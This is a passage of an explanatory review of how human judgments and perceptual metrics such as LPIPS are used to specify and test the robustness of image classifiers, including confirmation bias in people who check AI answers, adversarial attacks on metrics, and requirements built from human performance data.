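Someone who checks an AI system's work often knows its answer and expects it to be right. This makes confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports what one already believes, more likely. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested two simple remedies with people who knew that an AI model was usually but not always right.

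In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. On their own they got 55% right. They then questioned a chatbot, whose direct answers were right for exactly three of each person's four questions. Afterwards they got 71% right, less than the 75% they would have scored by copying those answers.

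As a remedy, half of the participants first read arguments for both options, written by the AI. They moved less toward the AI's answer, typically tripling the odds they gave it by the end, while the others multiplied those odds by five. They were not significantly more accurate overall (73% compared with 69%), but they did better on the questions the AI had got wrong. That last comparison was exploratory, so it needs repeating. Paying for good questioning strategies made no significant difference.

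The second study gave people more time and better resources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they gave an initial probability, read the AI's answer, researched it online for about 20 minutes and gave a final probability. As a remedy, half of them this time received a list of points to check, again written by the AI. The list did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without. Experts thought only about 40% of the points were likely to steer a layperson's research usefully.

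In both groups, people became more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. This also happened among later participants, who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people let any confirmed detail raise their confidence in the AI's conclusion.

That explanation is plausible, but the second study does not isolate it. Everyone in the main experiment saw the AI's answer before researching, and web searches may mislead people on the same questions that misled the AI. Separating the two effects would require a randomly assigned group that researched the same questions without seeing the answer. The researchers recruited ten people to work without AI, but did not assign them randomly. These ten averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, with individual scores from 50% to 90%. The first study is better evidence that expectations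 matter, because participants were randomly assigned to read both sides, and those who did moved less toward the AI's answer.

A panel's approval of an AI system's answer may therefore partly measure the panel's trust in the system. Hiding the answer until raters have committed to their own would reduce the effect of that trust, but this is impossible when raters have to judge the answer itself, as with a long report. Researchers can still avoid telling raters which system wrote the answer and how often that system is right.

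### Asking the same person twice

A rater may also answer differently the second time, even when nothing else has changed. Reznik and colleagues showed each participant 30 of the pictures again at the end of a roughly 20-minute session. They used inconsistent answers, along with signs such as very fast responses, to exclude 4 of 64 people for careless work. This check catches people who click at random, but a careful person can also give inconsistent answers about an ambiguous picture.

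Disagreement between two raters doesn't prove that they see a picture differently. Suppose someone has a 70% chance of answering "lion" each time they see a certain picture, and a 30% chance of giving one other answer. If they see it twice and answer independently, their answers will match 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Two different people with those same chances, answering independently, will also match 58% of the time.

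Under the same assumption, people agree with themselves at least as often, on average, as they agree with each other. The 81.3% agreement between participants in Reznik and colleagues' experiment is therefore compatible with any rate of self-agreement from about 81% to 100%. If the rate were about 81%, all the disagreement would come from people changing their own answers, and several answers from one person would be as good as one answer each from several people. If it were 100%, all the disagreement would come from differences between people's settled views, so only a larger or different panel could change the result.

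The digit experiment suggests that at least some differences between people are stable. When Wei and colleagues adjusted their model to each person, it predicted that person's answers to new digits about 5 percentage points more accurately than a model of the whole group did. Predictions improved for 241 of the 246 people.

Having people judge the same item twice in one session probably overstates their consistency, because they may remember their first answer. A longer gap, such as the two months in Chew and colleagues' study, makes this less likely. Judgments that are consistent under one set of conditions may still change under another. When Reiter and colleagues tested AI models that labeled the tweets, a model's labels agreed closely across repeats of the same task design (a median kappa of 0.91) but less closely across different designs (0.76).

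A model can agree with a rater more often than the rater agrees with themselves, so self-agreement is not the highest score a model could reach. If a rater says "lion" 90% of the time, a model that always says "lion" will match the rater 90% of the time, but two of the rater's own answers will match only 82% of the time. Reznik and colleagues' data show a similar gap between people. The majority answer of nine other participants matched a person's answer about 86% of the time, while a single other participant's answer matched it 81.3% of the time.

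### A driver's glance or an unhurried labeler

A specification could define the correct answer as the one people give under the conditions in which they normally do a task, or under ideal conditions, with plenty of time, good information and no expectations. For a car's camera system, the judge could be a driver who glances at the road or a labeler who studies a still picture on a large screen. Suppose a branch partly hides a stop sign. The labeler always finds it, but 60% of drivers miss it at a glance.

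The case for using the driver as the standard is that driving is the task people do. Drivers can't freeze the road and zoom in, so requiring a car to match the labeler might keep a car off the road that is safer than any driver. The driver is also the right judge of whether people on the road would notice something, such as a sticker on a sign, because a labeler may spot a faint mark that no driver would.

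But a reference based on drivers' judgments includes their mistakes. Most drivers miss the hidden sign, so a majority vote would count a car that stops for it as wrong. An attacker who can mislead hurried people, as Elsayed and colleagues did, could also change which answer counts as correct.

The labeler's answer is better evidence than the driver's of whether the sign is there. A camera system can process every frame and does not get distracted, so there is little reason to include a driver's lapses in its reference. Goodfellow's hope for machines that are harder to fool than people also requires a reference unaffected by a hurried person's mistakes.

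Nobody judges under ideal conditions. "Unlimited time" always means some particular amount of time, and more time does not reliably remove errors. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' second study grew more confident in wrong answers after 20 minutes of research. Recchia and colleagues describe an ideal judge as someone who has no prior leaning and doesn't know which answer the AI favors, and they expect that real evaluators will often fall short of this. A specification that appeals to ideal conditions still has to state how much time the judge gets, what they may look up and what they already know.

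For questions of fact, a specification can use both unhurried and hurried judgments. Unhurried labelers decide whether there is a sign, and drivers who glance at the same scene show how well people do. If drivers miss the hidden sign 60% of the time and the car misses it 10% of the time, the car does far better, but each of its misses still counts as an error. Elsayed and colleagues' experiment worked this way, scoring hurried viewers against labels that people had given the original photographs.

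This division does not work when researchers are studying people's reactions. A rater who studies a tweet for ten minutes with a definition of offensive language at hand may be a worse judge of whether it offends people scrolling past than a rater who only glances at it. To find out, researchers should show raters the tweet in a feed, for about as long as people normally look at a tweet.

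## Perceptual distance as a substitute for human raters

Even a reliable panel working under good conditions cannot look at every picture that matters for a classifier's robustness. Developers usually make a classifier robust by training it on altered pictures, which an attack algorithm keeps recomputing during training. Tramèr and colleagues, for example, trained digit classifiers by going through MNIST's 60,000 training pictures ten times, altering each picture in 40 small steps on every pass. That makes 24 million candidate pictures. One person spending three seconds on each would need 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work, to check whether they still looked like the originals.

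Human raters cannot help with certification, a mathematical proof that no change within a stated bound will alter the classifier's answer. The proof covers every image within the bound, so it needs a formula that defines which images those are. Attack algorithms also need a formula, because they calculate at each step which small change to make next. Researchers therefore use a perceptual distance, a computed number meant to estimate how different two images look to people.

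Adding up the differences between pixels is a poor substitute for human raters. Tramèr and colleagues show a photograph of a goldfinch next to one version in which a pineapple has replaced the bird and another with random noise added. Both versions are equally far from the original in pixel distance, but the noise is imperceptible.

### How LPIPS computes a distance

The best-known alternative is LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, which Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) introduced in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. It relies on a neural network that somebody has already trained for another purpose, usually to classify photographs. Each layer of such a network turns a picture into a grid, with a list of numbers at every position. The numbers, called channels, indicate how strongly various patterns are present there. LPIPS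 treats two pictures as similar if they produce similar numbers. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run both pictures through the network and record the channels at every position in several layers (five for AlexNet, an older and fairly small network).
2. Rescale the list at each position so that its squares add up to 1.
3. Subtract one picture's list from the other's, multiply each difference by a weight for that channel, and add up the squares.
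4. Average the results over all positions in a layer, then add up the layers.

As a formula:

d(x, x₀) = Σ_l (1/N_l) Σ_i ‖w_l ⊙ (a_li − b_li)‖²

Here l is the layer, i is the position, and N_l is the number of positions in the layer. The rescaled lists for the two pictures are a_li and b_li, w_l holds the weights, and ⊙ means multiplying channel by channel.

Suppose a position has two channels, with values 3 and 4 in the original picture and 4 and 3 in the altered one. Rescaling gives 0.6 and 0.8 for the original and 0.8 and 0.6 for the altered picture. With both weights set to 1, this position contributes 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 to the distance. If the altered picture had values 6 and 8 instead, rescaling would give 0.6 and 0.8 again, and the contribution would be zero. The distance therefore depends on the relative strengths of the patterns at each position, not on their overall strength.

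Researchers can leave all the weights at 1 or fit them to human judgments. Zhang and colleagues fitted them by showing people an original image and two distorted versions and asking which version was closer to the original. A small additional network predicted each choice from the two LPIPS distances, and training adjusted the weights to improve the predictions. With AlexNet, they fitted only 1,152 weights and left the rest of the network unchanged. They did not allow negative weights, because these would have made some larger differences between images reduce the measured distance.

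### The judgments behind it

Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 of these judgments from Mechanical Turk workers, who spent about three seconds on each choice. Some distortions were ordinary, such as blur, noise, shifts and compression, and others came from 96 neural networks that the researchers had trained briefly to produce typical artifacts. A separate group of test pictures came from real programs that sharpen, colorize or deblur images or fill in missing video frames. All the pictures were patches of 64 by 64 pixels, a small size chosen partly so that people would judge how a picture looked and not what it showed. The data are therefore less informative about whole photographs, where people also respond to the content.

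The choice is also partly a matter of taste, because a worker who sees one blurred patch and one with the wrong color decides which flaw matters more. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a second test with 28,800 judgments, in which workers saw two patches for one second each, a quarter of a second apart, and said whether they were the same or different. That question has a correct answer, and a good metric should assign small distances to the pairs that people confuse.

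People's answers were still noisy. The researchers mixed in check pairs, 80% of them identical and the rest obviously different. Workers called 70.4% of these pairs "same", so they must have called at least 12% of the identical pairs "different" (1 − 0.704/0.8). A requirement that nobody reports a difference would therefore fail even for unaltered pictures.

Zhang and colleagues scored each metric by how often its choice between two patches matched an individual person's judgment. If four of five people chose the left patch, a metric that also chose it got 80% credit. Guessing would score 50%.

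| Share of judgments matched | Artificial distortions | Real programs | All six test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human consistency | 82.6% | 69.5% | 73.9% |
| Pixel distance | 68.9% | 60.3% | 63.2% |
| SSIM, an older formula based on image structure | 69.7% | 59.8% | 63.1% |
| Untrained network | 70.6% | 61.1% | 64.3% |
| AlexNet, all weights 1 | 76.8% | 65.0% | 68.9% |
| AlexNet, fitted weights | 78.7% | 65.3% | 69.8% |
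| VGG, whole network retrained on the judgments | 81.4% | 64.0% | 69.8% |

With all weights at 1, the three networks trained to classify photographs scored between 67% and 69%, while most of the older metrics scored near 63%. Training on photographs evidently produces numbers that track human judgments of similarity, although nobody had trained these networks for that. After the researchers retrained all of VGG, a larger network, on judgments of artificial distortions, it came within about a point of human consistency on distortions of that kind. On the real programs, it did slightly worse than AlexNet with fitted weights. This matters for security because an attacker can use a distortion that the metric's developers never collected judgments about.

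Metrics that did well on the choice test also did well on the same-or-different test, with a correlation of 0.928 between the two sets of scores. The correlation compares metrics' overall scores, so it supports using either test to decide which metric is better. It does not mean that any metric can predict which particular pairs people will confuse.

### Beating the human ceiling

The 73.9% in the table is a human ceiling, the score a human rater would get against the same reference. If a share p of people prefer the more popular patch, two randomly chosen people both pick it with probability p² and both pick the other with probability (1 − p)², so the expected human score is p² + (1 − p)². A metric that always picks the more popular patch scores p.

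When 80% of people choose the same answer (p = 0.8), a person scores 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68 on average, while a metric that always picks the majority answer scores 0.80. The same effect allows a model to match a rater more often than the rater's own answers match each other. The metric's advantage is (1 − p)(2p − 1), which is zero when people are unanimous or evenly split and peaks at 12.5 percentage points when p is 0.75. A metric can therefore beat the "human ceiling" without judging similarity more accurately than people do, and the same applies to AI judges that rate text.

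The 73.9% probably also overstates how often two people agree. Each test item had five judgments, and putting their shares into the formula is equivalent to drawing two judgments with replacement, which compares a judgment with itself a fifth of the time. After a four-to-one vote, for example, the formula gives 68%, but only six of the ten possible pairs of people agree. If Zhang and colleagues used the observed shares, as their description suggests, two different people agreed only about 67% of the time ((0.739 − 0.2)/0.8). AlexNet with all weights set to 1 was already slightly above that.

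A metric that scores 70% still has room to improve. With five judgments per item and 73.9% consistency, always picking the majority would score between 78% and 84%, depending on how the votes were spread. Part of that score is chance that no metric could predict, since a majority of five can go either way on a close item. Even so, the majority score is a better measure of the room for improvement than a typical person's score.

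Hepburn, Santos-Rodriguez and Portilla (2024), in *Evaluating Perceptual Distance Models by Fitting Binomial Distributions*, object to reducing each item to a binary decision, because this treats a unanimous vote like a near tie. They instead convert a metric's two distances into a probability that a person will choose the left patch, then calculate how probable the actual votes were. Suppose one metric implies a probability of 55% and another 95%. Both pick the left patch, so binary scoring treats them the same. If all five people chose left, that result had a probability of 5% (0.55⁵) under the first metric and 77% under the second. If the vote was three to two for left, the probabilities were 34% and 2%.

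The scoring method can change which metric ranks higher. On the LPIPS test data, a rival metric called PIM agreed with slightly more human judgments than LPIPS (69.7% against 68.9%), but LPIPS assigned the actual votes a higher probability. Probabilities are more useful for setting a bound on visible change because they distinguish a change that 5% of people would notice from one that 45% would.

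### A threat model built on LPIPS

A threat model states which changes an attacker may make. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, wanted one that covers every change people cannot see. In their ideal version, an altered picture x̃ is allowed if its true perceptual distance from the original x is below the threshold at which people notice a difference. Nobody can compute that distance, so they substituted LPIPS, with all weights at 1 and a square root over the total. In the resulting *neural perceptual threat model*, x̃ is an adversarial example for a classifier f if

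f(x̃) ≠ y and d(x, x̃) ≤ ε

where y is the correct label of the original and ε is the bound.

To check the substitution, they repeated Zhang and colleagues' same-or-different test with whole photographs. They used seven kinds of attack, each at three strengths: two that limit pixel changes, one that shifts pixels, one that recolors the picture, one that exploits JPEG compression, and two of their own that search within an LPIPS bound. They collected about 14,000 judgments of 2,800 pairs and defined an attack's perceptibility as the share of its pairs that people called different. People called 4.1% of identical pairs different, so even an invisible attack would not score zero.

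Across attacks, average LPIPS distance, computed with AlexNet, correlated with perceptibility at r = 0.94. Pixel distance correlated less well than LPIPS computed with an untrained network. This is good evidence that LPIPS ranks attacks in roughly the right order, but a threat model has to classify individual pictures. Suppose an attack changes every photograph by the same LPIPS distance, and people notice the change only in the half with a clear sky. The attack's averages could fit the trend perfectly, but the distance would not distinguish visible changes from invisible ones. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that the true threshold may differ from picture to picture, but they use a single bound for all pictures.

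They then trained classifiers against this threat model by repeatedly searching within the LPIPS bound for pictures that each classifier got badly wrong, and training it on those. The table shows results for 100 categories of photographs. A picture counted as correct under "all five attacks" only if the classifier got it right under each of the five attacks not based on LPIPS.

| Trained on | Unaltered pictures | All five attacks | Strongest LPIPS attack |
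|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Attacks with a limit on each pixel's change | 81.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Attacks with a limit on total pixel change | 75.3% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| Attacks within an LPIPS bound | 72.6% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

The classifier trained with LPIPS did far better than the others against the five attacks, even though it had not been trained on any of them. The researchers' explanation is that equally visible attacks have similar LPIPS distances but very different pixel distances. A pixel bound wide enough to include all five attacks would also include enormous changes, and training on those works poorly.

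These gains do not depend on LPIPS matching human vision exactly, because a training method only has to produce a better classifier. The broad definition was useful as a training target, but no classifier in the study came close to meeting it. As the last column shows, even the best one failed on nearly every picture when tested against the threat model itself.

### Ranking models or passing them

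A metric can be good enough to compare models but unusable for a fixed requirement. In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) started from random noise and adjusted it until a network's internal representation of it nearly matched that of a target photograph. They then asked people whether the result looked more like the target or the starting noise. If people chose the target, the network's representation matched human judgment about which images count as the same. Because asking people about many models would be expensive, the researchers wanted to use LPIPS instead, so they ran the test both ways and compared the results.

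| Share of results closer to the target | People | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, trained to resist attacks | 93.2% | 53.4% |
| ResNet50, trained to resist attacks | 99.5% | 53.6% |
| VGG16, trained to resist attacks | 95.5% | 59.4% |
| The same three networks with ordinary training | 0% to 5% | 0% to 1% |

Nanda and colleagues concluded that LPIPS is a reliable proxy because it ranks models much as people do. The two rankings agree on the large gap between attack-resistant and ordinary networks, but differ among the three attack-resistant ones, where people ranked ResNet50 first and LPIPS ranked VGG16 first. The LPIPS figures also varied by about 20 points depending on which network computed the distance. If 90% of the results had to look like the target, all three networks would pass with human raters but fail with LPIPS.

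### Fooling the metric

LPIPS is a neural network, so it can have adversarial examples too. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, looked for them in Zhang and colleagues' test data. They kept the 12,227 items on which all five people had chosen the same patch. LPIPS with AlexNet agreed with the people on 11,303 of these. The researchers then altered the patch that LPIPS rated as closer, trying to make LPIPS choose the other one.

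Changing pixels by at most about 4 steps on the 255-step scale reversed LPIPS's choice on 78% of the items it had got right. Changing just one pixel reversed 82%. The first method reversed only 24% of pixel distance's correct choices, but pixel distance had matched people on fewer items to begin with. Another learned metric, DISTS, was almost as accurate as LPIPS and resisted the first method about as well as pixel distance, but the single-pixel attack reversed 67% of its correct choices.

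An attacker doesn't need access to the metric. Ghildyal and Liu fooled LPIPS with patches whose pixels they had shifted slightly, then tried the same patches on other metrics. The patches reversed between 2% and 31% of those metrics' correct choices. Checking a result with a second metric would therefore catch many of these attacks, but not all.

The researchers used the size of the pixel errors and their own inspection, without asking raters, to judge that the changes were invisible. That is probably adequate for changes of 4 steps to patches on which five people had all agreed. It is less convincing for the single-pixel attack, because one bright dot on a 64-by-64-pixel patch can be easy to see.

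The attacks increased the LPIPS distance of a patch that, to the researchers at least, looked unchanged. In Laidlaw and colleagues' threat model, such a change could fall outside the bound, so a defense built on LPIPS would not cover it even though nobody could see it. The opposite error, a small LPIPS distance for a plainly visible change, would put pictures inside the bound that do not belong there. Laidlaw and colleagues' study offers some reassurance about this error, because it included two attacks that search within an LPIPS bound, and their visibility still fit the general trend. But those attacks were designed to fool a classifier, and an attacker who sought the most visible change at a given LPIPS distance might find worse cases.

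### Changes that alter the correct answer

A bound that allows visible changes may allow some that change what the picture shows. A classifier that keeps its answer is then wrong, but the test still counts it as robust. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, give a simple example. Suppose a digit classifier first turns every pixel above half brightness white and every pixel below it black. This step removes most small changes, which makes the classifier very robust by the usual measure. But it also removes gray strokes just below half brightness, so an attacker can use them to turn a 1 into a 4 for any human reader while the classifier still receives a 1.

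Tramèr and colleagues automated the search for changes that stay within a set bound but alter the label people give an image. For each digit, their program searched the training set for a different digit that could be rotated, shifted or resized to closely match it. The program then altered the original to resemble that digit as much as the bound allowed. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, people gave 37% of the altered digits a new label. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor under the same limit, and people gave 88% of these a new label.

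The researchers tested these digits on a certified classifier, whose developers had proved that it would give the correct original label for 87% of the standard test digits after any change within that limit. On the automatically altered digits, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 60% of the time, according to the paper's introduction, or 63%, according to its results section. On the hand-altered digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time. A classifier that always gave the original label would score about the same, since people kept that label for 63% of the automatically altered digits and 12% of the hand-altered ones.

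The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the classifier's answer would stay the same within a bound where the correct answer could change. The bound of 0.4 can fairly be criticized as too large for handwritten digits, but a smaller one doesn't entirely remove the problem. Tramèr and colleagues found that even classifiers trained to resist changes of less than 0.1 did worse on the altered digits than a classifier with no defense. Learning to ignore small changes apparently made them ignore some larger, meaningful ones.

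The problem extends beyond digits. Tramèr and colleagues cite an experiment in which pixel changes of 16 steps out of 255 made a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet category. Random changes of the same size meant nothing to people. A limit on the size of pixel changes cannot distinguish the two cases, which is the main argument for replacing it with a perceptual distance.

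### Why a perfect distance would be a perfect classifier

Tramèr and colleagues also proved a limit on how good any such distance can be. They call a distance *aligned* with the labeling oracle if pictures with the same label are always closer to each other than to any picture with a different label. In symbols, if x and x₁ have the same label and x₂ has another, then

dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂)

Their lemma states that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as constructing a classifier that always agrees with the oracle.

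The proof turns an aligned distance into a perfect classifier and vice versa. Suppose somebody has an aligned distance for handwritten digits. They can take one labeled example of each digit and measure how far a new picture is from each of the ten. The closest example must have the same label as the new picture, so copying that label always gives the right answer. Somebody who instead has a perfect classifier can define the distance between two pictures as 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it does not, and this distance is aligned.

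If developers could build an aligned distance, they would not need to train a robust classifier, because they could classify inputs using only the distance and ten examples. This rules out perfecting the distance first and then using it to certify classifiers.

Imperfect distances can be useful despite the lemma. Alignment is a very strong condition because it requires any two cats to be closer to each other than either is to any dog, however different the cats look. The 0-or-1 distance in the proof meets this condition but doesn't measure how similar images look. A robustness bound only has to include the changes that people would overlook and exclude those that change the label, and LPIPS can do this better than pixel distance without being aligned.

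But any distance that is not aligned still involves some compromise. For at least one picture, some harmless change will have a larger distance than some change that alters the label. If the bound is below both distances, the classifier may fail on the harmless change, and if it is above both, the classifier has to ignore the change that alters the label.

Alignment also depends on the task. A black cat must be closer to a white cat than to a black dog if the task is to name the animal, but closer to the black dog if the task is to name the color, so no single distance can satisfy both tasks.

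### Similar in what respect?

Zhang and colleagues recognized this difficulty in 2018, asking whether a red circle is more similar to a red square or to a blue circle. Later metrics deal with it in different ways. In 2023, Stephanie Fu and colleagues introduced DreamSim, which learned from human judgments of generated images that differ in larger ways than blur or noise. *CLPIPS* (Trinh, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2026) reports that DreamSim does better than LPIPS in some settings where content matters. It also cites a 2025 result in which features from large pretrained models brought low-level similarity metrics closer to human judgments.

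Trinh and colleagues adapted LPIPS to a particular group of people. Twenty participants each tried to recreate ten target pictures with an image generator, making ten attempts per target, and then ranked their attempts by similarity to the target. The researchers refitted only the weights of LPIPS to these rankings, and the new version matched the rankings better than the original. Refitting is easy, but it makes the choice of raters part of the metric. If two companies each fitted LPIPS to their own staff, they would get different distances for the same pair of images, and the same bound ε would allow different changes.

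A more direct solution is to state which aspect of the pictures to compare. For *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) collected about a million judgments of some 24,000 sets of three images. People chose the odd one out based on a stated aspect, such as lighting, pose or background, so the same three images could have several correct answers. LPIPS matched 46.2% of the judgments and DreamSim 50.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Both give a pair of images the same score whichever aspect people were asked about, so they could not have done well. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best general-purpose model tested, matched 58.4%. A model that the researchers trained on their own data matched about 65%.

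The paper compares these scores with a human consensus of 67.5%, calculated with the ceiling formula for three options, y₁² + y₂² + y₃², where each y is the share of people who chose that image. If five people split three, one and one, the formula gives 0.44, while always choosing the most popular image would score 0.60. The paper describes the calculation as drawing two responses independently from the recorded votes, so a vote can again match itself. With at most five votes per question, two different people would have agreed at most about 59% of the time. By that measure, Gemini 3.1 Pro was already close to a typical person, and the model trained for the task did better than one.

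Researchers often still test newer metrics against the 2018 judgments. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) used them as its test of low-level similarity. *A new Image Similarity Metric* (2026) used them to test a more transparent formula, which agreed with people more than the other low-level metrics did. Its agreement was close to that of the neural metrics. *AlignFace* (2026) tested a face metric on people's choices between faces and compared it with LPIPS and DreamSim. Results from such a test are more relevant to a face recognition system than a good score on small distorted patches.

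A specification that uses the term "perceptually similar" needs to state the purpose of the comparison. If nobody should notice a change, a metric validated with same-or-different tests is the natural choice. If a traffic sign must keep its meaning, the metric should be sensitive to the shape of the symbol and largely insensitive to dirt and shadows. In both cases, people still have to check samples of the altered pictures, including some that an attacker has optimized against the metric, because the correlations in the studies above come mostly from pictures that nobody designed to fool it.

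### When the input is text

For text, people judge whether two inputs mean the same thing rather than whether they look the same, and the number of changed letters replaces pixel distance. Suppose a chatbot reads "An occasional dose of ibuprofen is safe with lisinopril." Changing "safe" to "unsafe" adds two letters and reverses the advice. Rewriting the sentence as "People on that blood pressure drug can take ibuprofen now and then" changes nearly every word but keeps the advice. A limit on changed letters would therefore allow the dangerous edit and forbid the harmless one.

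Tramèr and colleagues cite a 2019 project by Divyansh Kaushik and others as the counterpart of their altered digits. In that project, people made the smallest edits that would change a document's meaning. A model that gives the same answer before and after such an edit has the same fault as the certified digit classifier.

Developers could replace the letter count with a distance computed by a language model, much as LPIPS replaced pixel distance. The lemma still applies because its definition of alignment covers any kind of input. If a distance always put sentences that call the combination safe closer to each other than to sentences that call it unsafe, one example of each would be enough to classify every such sentence correctly.

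A perceptual distance depends on whose judgments it is fitted to. One fitted to lay readers' judgments might put "safe for most people" close to "safe if your kidneys are healthy", and would then measure the loss of the kidney warning as a small change.

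## Turning human test results into a pass or fail requirement

A perceptual distance estimates how much a picture has changed, but someone must decide how much change a classifier has to tolerate. One way to set that limit is to test people and find where they start making mistakes. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2020) proposed this for machine vision in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) put the idea into practice, from an experiment with about 2,000 people to an automatic check of 13 image classifiers. Their principle is that if a change does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the system's either.

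### From human answers to a tolerated range

The researchers first needed a common scale for changes as different as frost and blur. A filter's strength setting would not work, because brightening helps a dark photograph and ruins a bright one. They defined *visual change*, Δ_v, using two existing formulas. VSNR estimates whether people can see a change at all, and VIF estimates how much of the original's visual information survives, with 1 meaning all of it. If the change is invisible or improves the picture, Δ_v is 0. Otherwise,

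Δ_v = 1 − VIF

A picture that keeps 16% of its visual information therefore has a visual change of 0.84. The scale works for noise, blur and changes in light or color, but not for rotations or other changes of shape.

From a checklist of computer vision hazards, the researchers chose eight image alterations that could plausibly cause accidents, including frost, defocus blur and Gaussian noise (random speckle). For each alteration, they took 1,000 ImageNet photographs and made an altered copy of each. Five people judged each original and each altered copy. They saw the picture for 200 milliseconds, then a noise pattern, and answered whether the picture showed a car. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. This produced 80,000 answers, half of them about altered pictures.

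For each alteration, the researchers grouped the pairs into equal-width intervals of visual change and smoothed the results. They used a binomial test to check whether people did significantly worse in an interval than on the originals. The tolerated range was meant to end where people started to do significantly worse.

The stopping rule printed in the paper ends the range at the smallest t_k, the upper edge of an interval, for which p_k is at least 0.05. If p_k is an ordinary p-value, 0.05 or more means that the test found no significant fall, so the range would end at the first interval where people did fine. The published limits run from 0.28 to 0.98, which makes sense only if the researchers looked for values below 0.05. Even then, ending at the upper edge would include the interval in which people had already become worse. Anyone who reuses the method has to decide which inequality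 and which edge to use.

### Keeping accuracy and keeping predictions

Hu and colleagues turned the ranges into two requirements:

- **Keeping accuracy:** the classifier must be right at least as often on altered pictures within the range as on the originals.
- **Keeping predictions:** the classifier must repeat its answer to the original at least as often across the whole range as it does on barely altered pictures.

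The second requirement needs no correct labels, so developers can test it on unlabeled pictures. In a small example, a classifier got one of three photographs and two of six brightened copies right. It met the first requirement because its accuracy stayed at a third, but it failed the second because it changed its answer on one copy.

Each requirement has its own limit. For frost on ImageNet photographs, the classifier must preserve its accuracy for visual changes up to 0.84 and its predictions for changes up to 0.91. The researchers repeated the experiment with four alterations on the tiny pictures in CIFAR-10 and got different limits.

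| Alteration | ImageNet, accuracy | ImageNet, predictions | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-10, predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

People tolerated less frost and compression on CIFAR-10, probably because its pictures contain so little detail. But the limit for keeping predictions under contrast changes was three times as high. Hu and colleagues accept that each combination of task, image type and alteration needs its own human data. Even with the right data, a developer could be unsure which limit to meet, because the paper's table gives 0.87 for both requirements for brightness on ImageNet, while its text gives 0.8 and 0.86.

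The human data determine only the range. Within that range, the requirements compare the classifier's results with its own other results, not with people's. A program that answered "car" to every picture would meet the second requirement, because its prediction would never change. A usable specification therefore also needs a minimum accuracy on unaltered pictures.

### Checking ResNet50

To check ResNet50, a widely used classifier, against the noise requirement, the researchers drew 200 batches of 50 photographs and added noise within the tolerated range. Accuracy fell from 99.53% to 99.08%, an average drop of 0.0045, with a standard deviation of 0.0061. To pass with 95% confidence, the upper bound on the drop had to be zero or less:

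0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061 ≈ 0.0145

ResNet50 therefore failed. It also failed to keep its predictions, with an upper bound of about 0.0085. None of the 13 classifiers met the requirements with 95% confidence.

That result is weaker evidence about the classifiers than it seems, because the test allows no margin. If noise had no effect on a classifier's accuracy, its estimated drop would be zero on average, but it would pass only if the estimate fell at least 1.645 standard deviations below zero by chance, so it would fail 95% of the time. If the requirement had allowed a drop of up to 0.02, ResNet50 would have passed.

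The standard deviation is also questionable, because it measures how much results vary between batches of 50 pictures, and the average of 200 batches varies less. If the batches were independent, the average's standard deviation would be about 0.0004 (0.0061/√200) and the upper bound would be about 0.0052. ResNet50 would still fail, but some other classifiers might pass, such as one that beat its target for keeping predictions under frost by 0.0027.

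### What an average can hide

ResNet50's drop of 0.45 percentage points could be a slight decline at every noise level, or a decline of nine points on the noisiest 5% of pictures and none on the rest. The check does not distinguish the two, although the second would matter far more to someone driving in bad conditions. Gains can also offset losses. If brightening helps a classifier with night scenes but makes it miss white cars in sunshine, its average accuracy may not change. Hu and colleagues say they focus on typical cases rather than corner cases, so a classifier that passed could still fail on rare scenes.

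A later study by the same group compared people and classifiers at every level of change. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, recruited 7,718 people, used 14 alterations and had participants choose among 16 categories. They plotted accuracy against visual change for people and for each classifier, then calculated

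1 − (area by which the human curve lies above the classifier's) / (area under the human curve)

If people average 80% across all levels and the classifier trails them by 8 points on average, it scores 0.9. Levels where the classifier does better than people do not make up for levels where it does worse, so a score of 1 means that it at least matches the average person at every level. That would make 1 a natural pass mark. No classifier matched people across the whole range in both accuracy and consistency. The curve averages over all the pictures at a given level, so it can also hide poor performance on a rare kind of scene.

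*Reliability Requirements*, an online supplement, extends Hu and colleagues' method to finding objects in a picture. It estimates one range for precision (the share of reported objects that are really there) and another for recall (the share of objects in the picture that the system finds), then uses the smaller range.

### No significant fall is not the same as no fall

Hu and colleagues' method assumes that a change does not affect people until a test shows otherwise, but it requires proof that the change does not affect a classifier.

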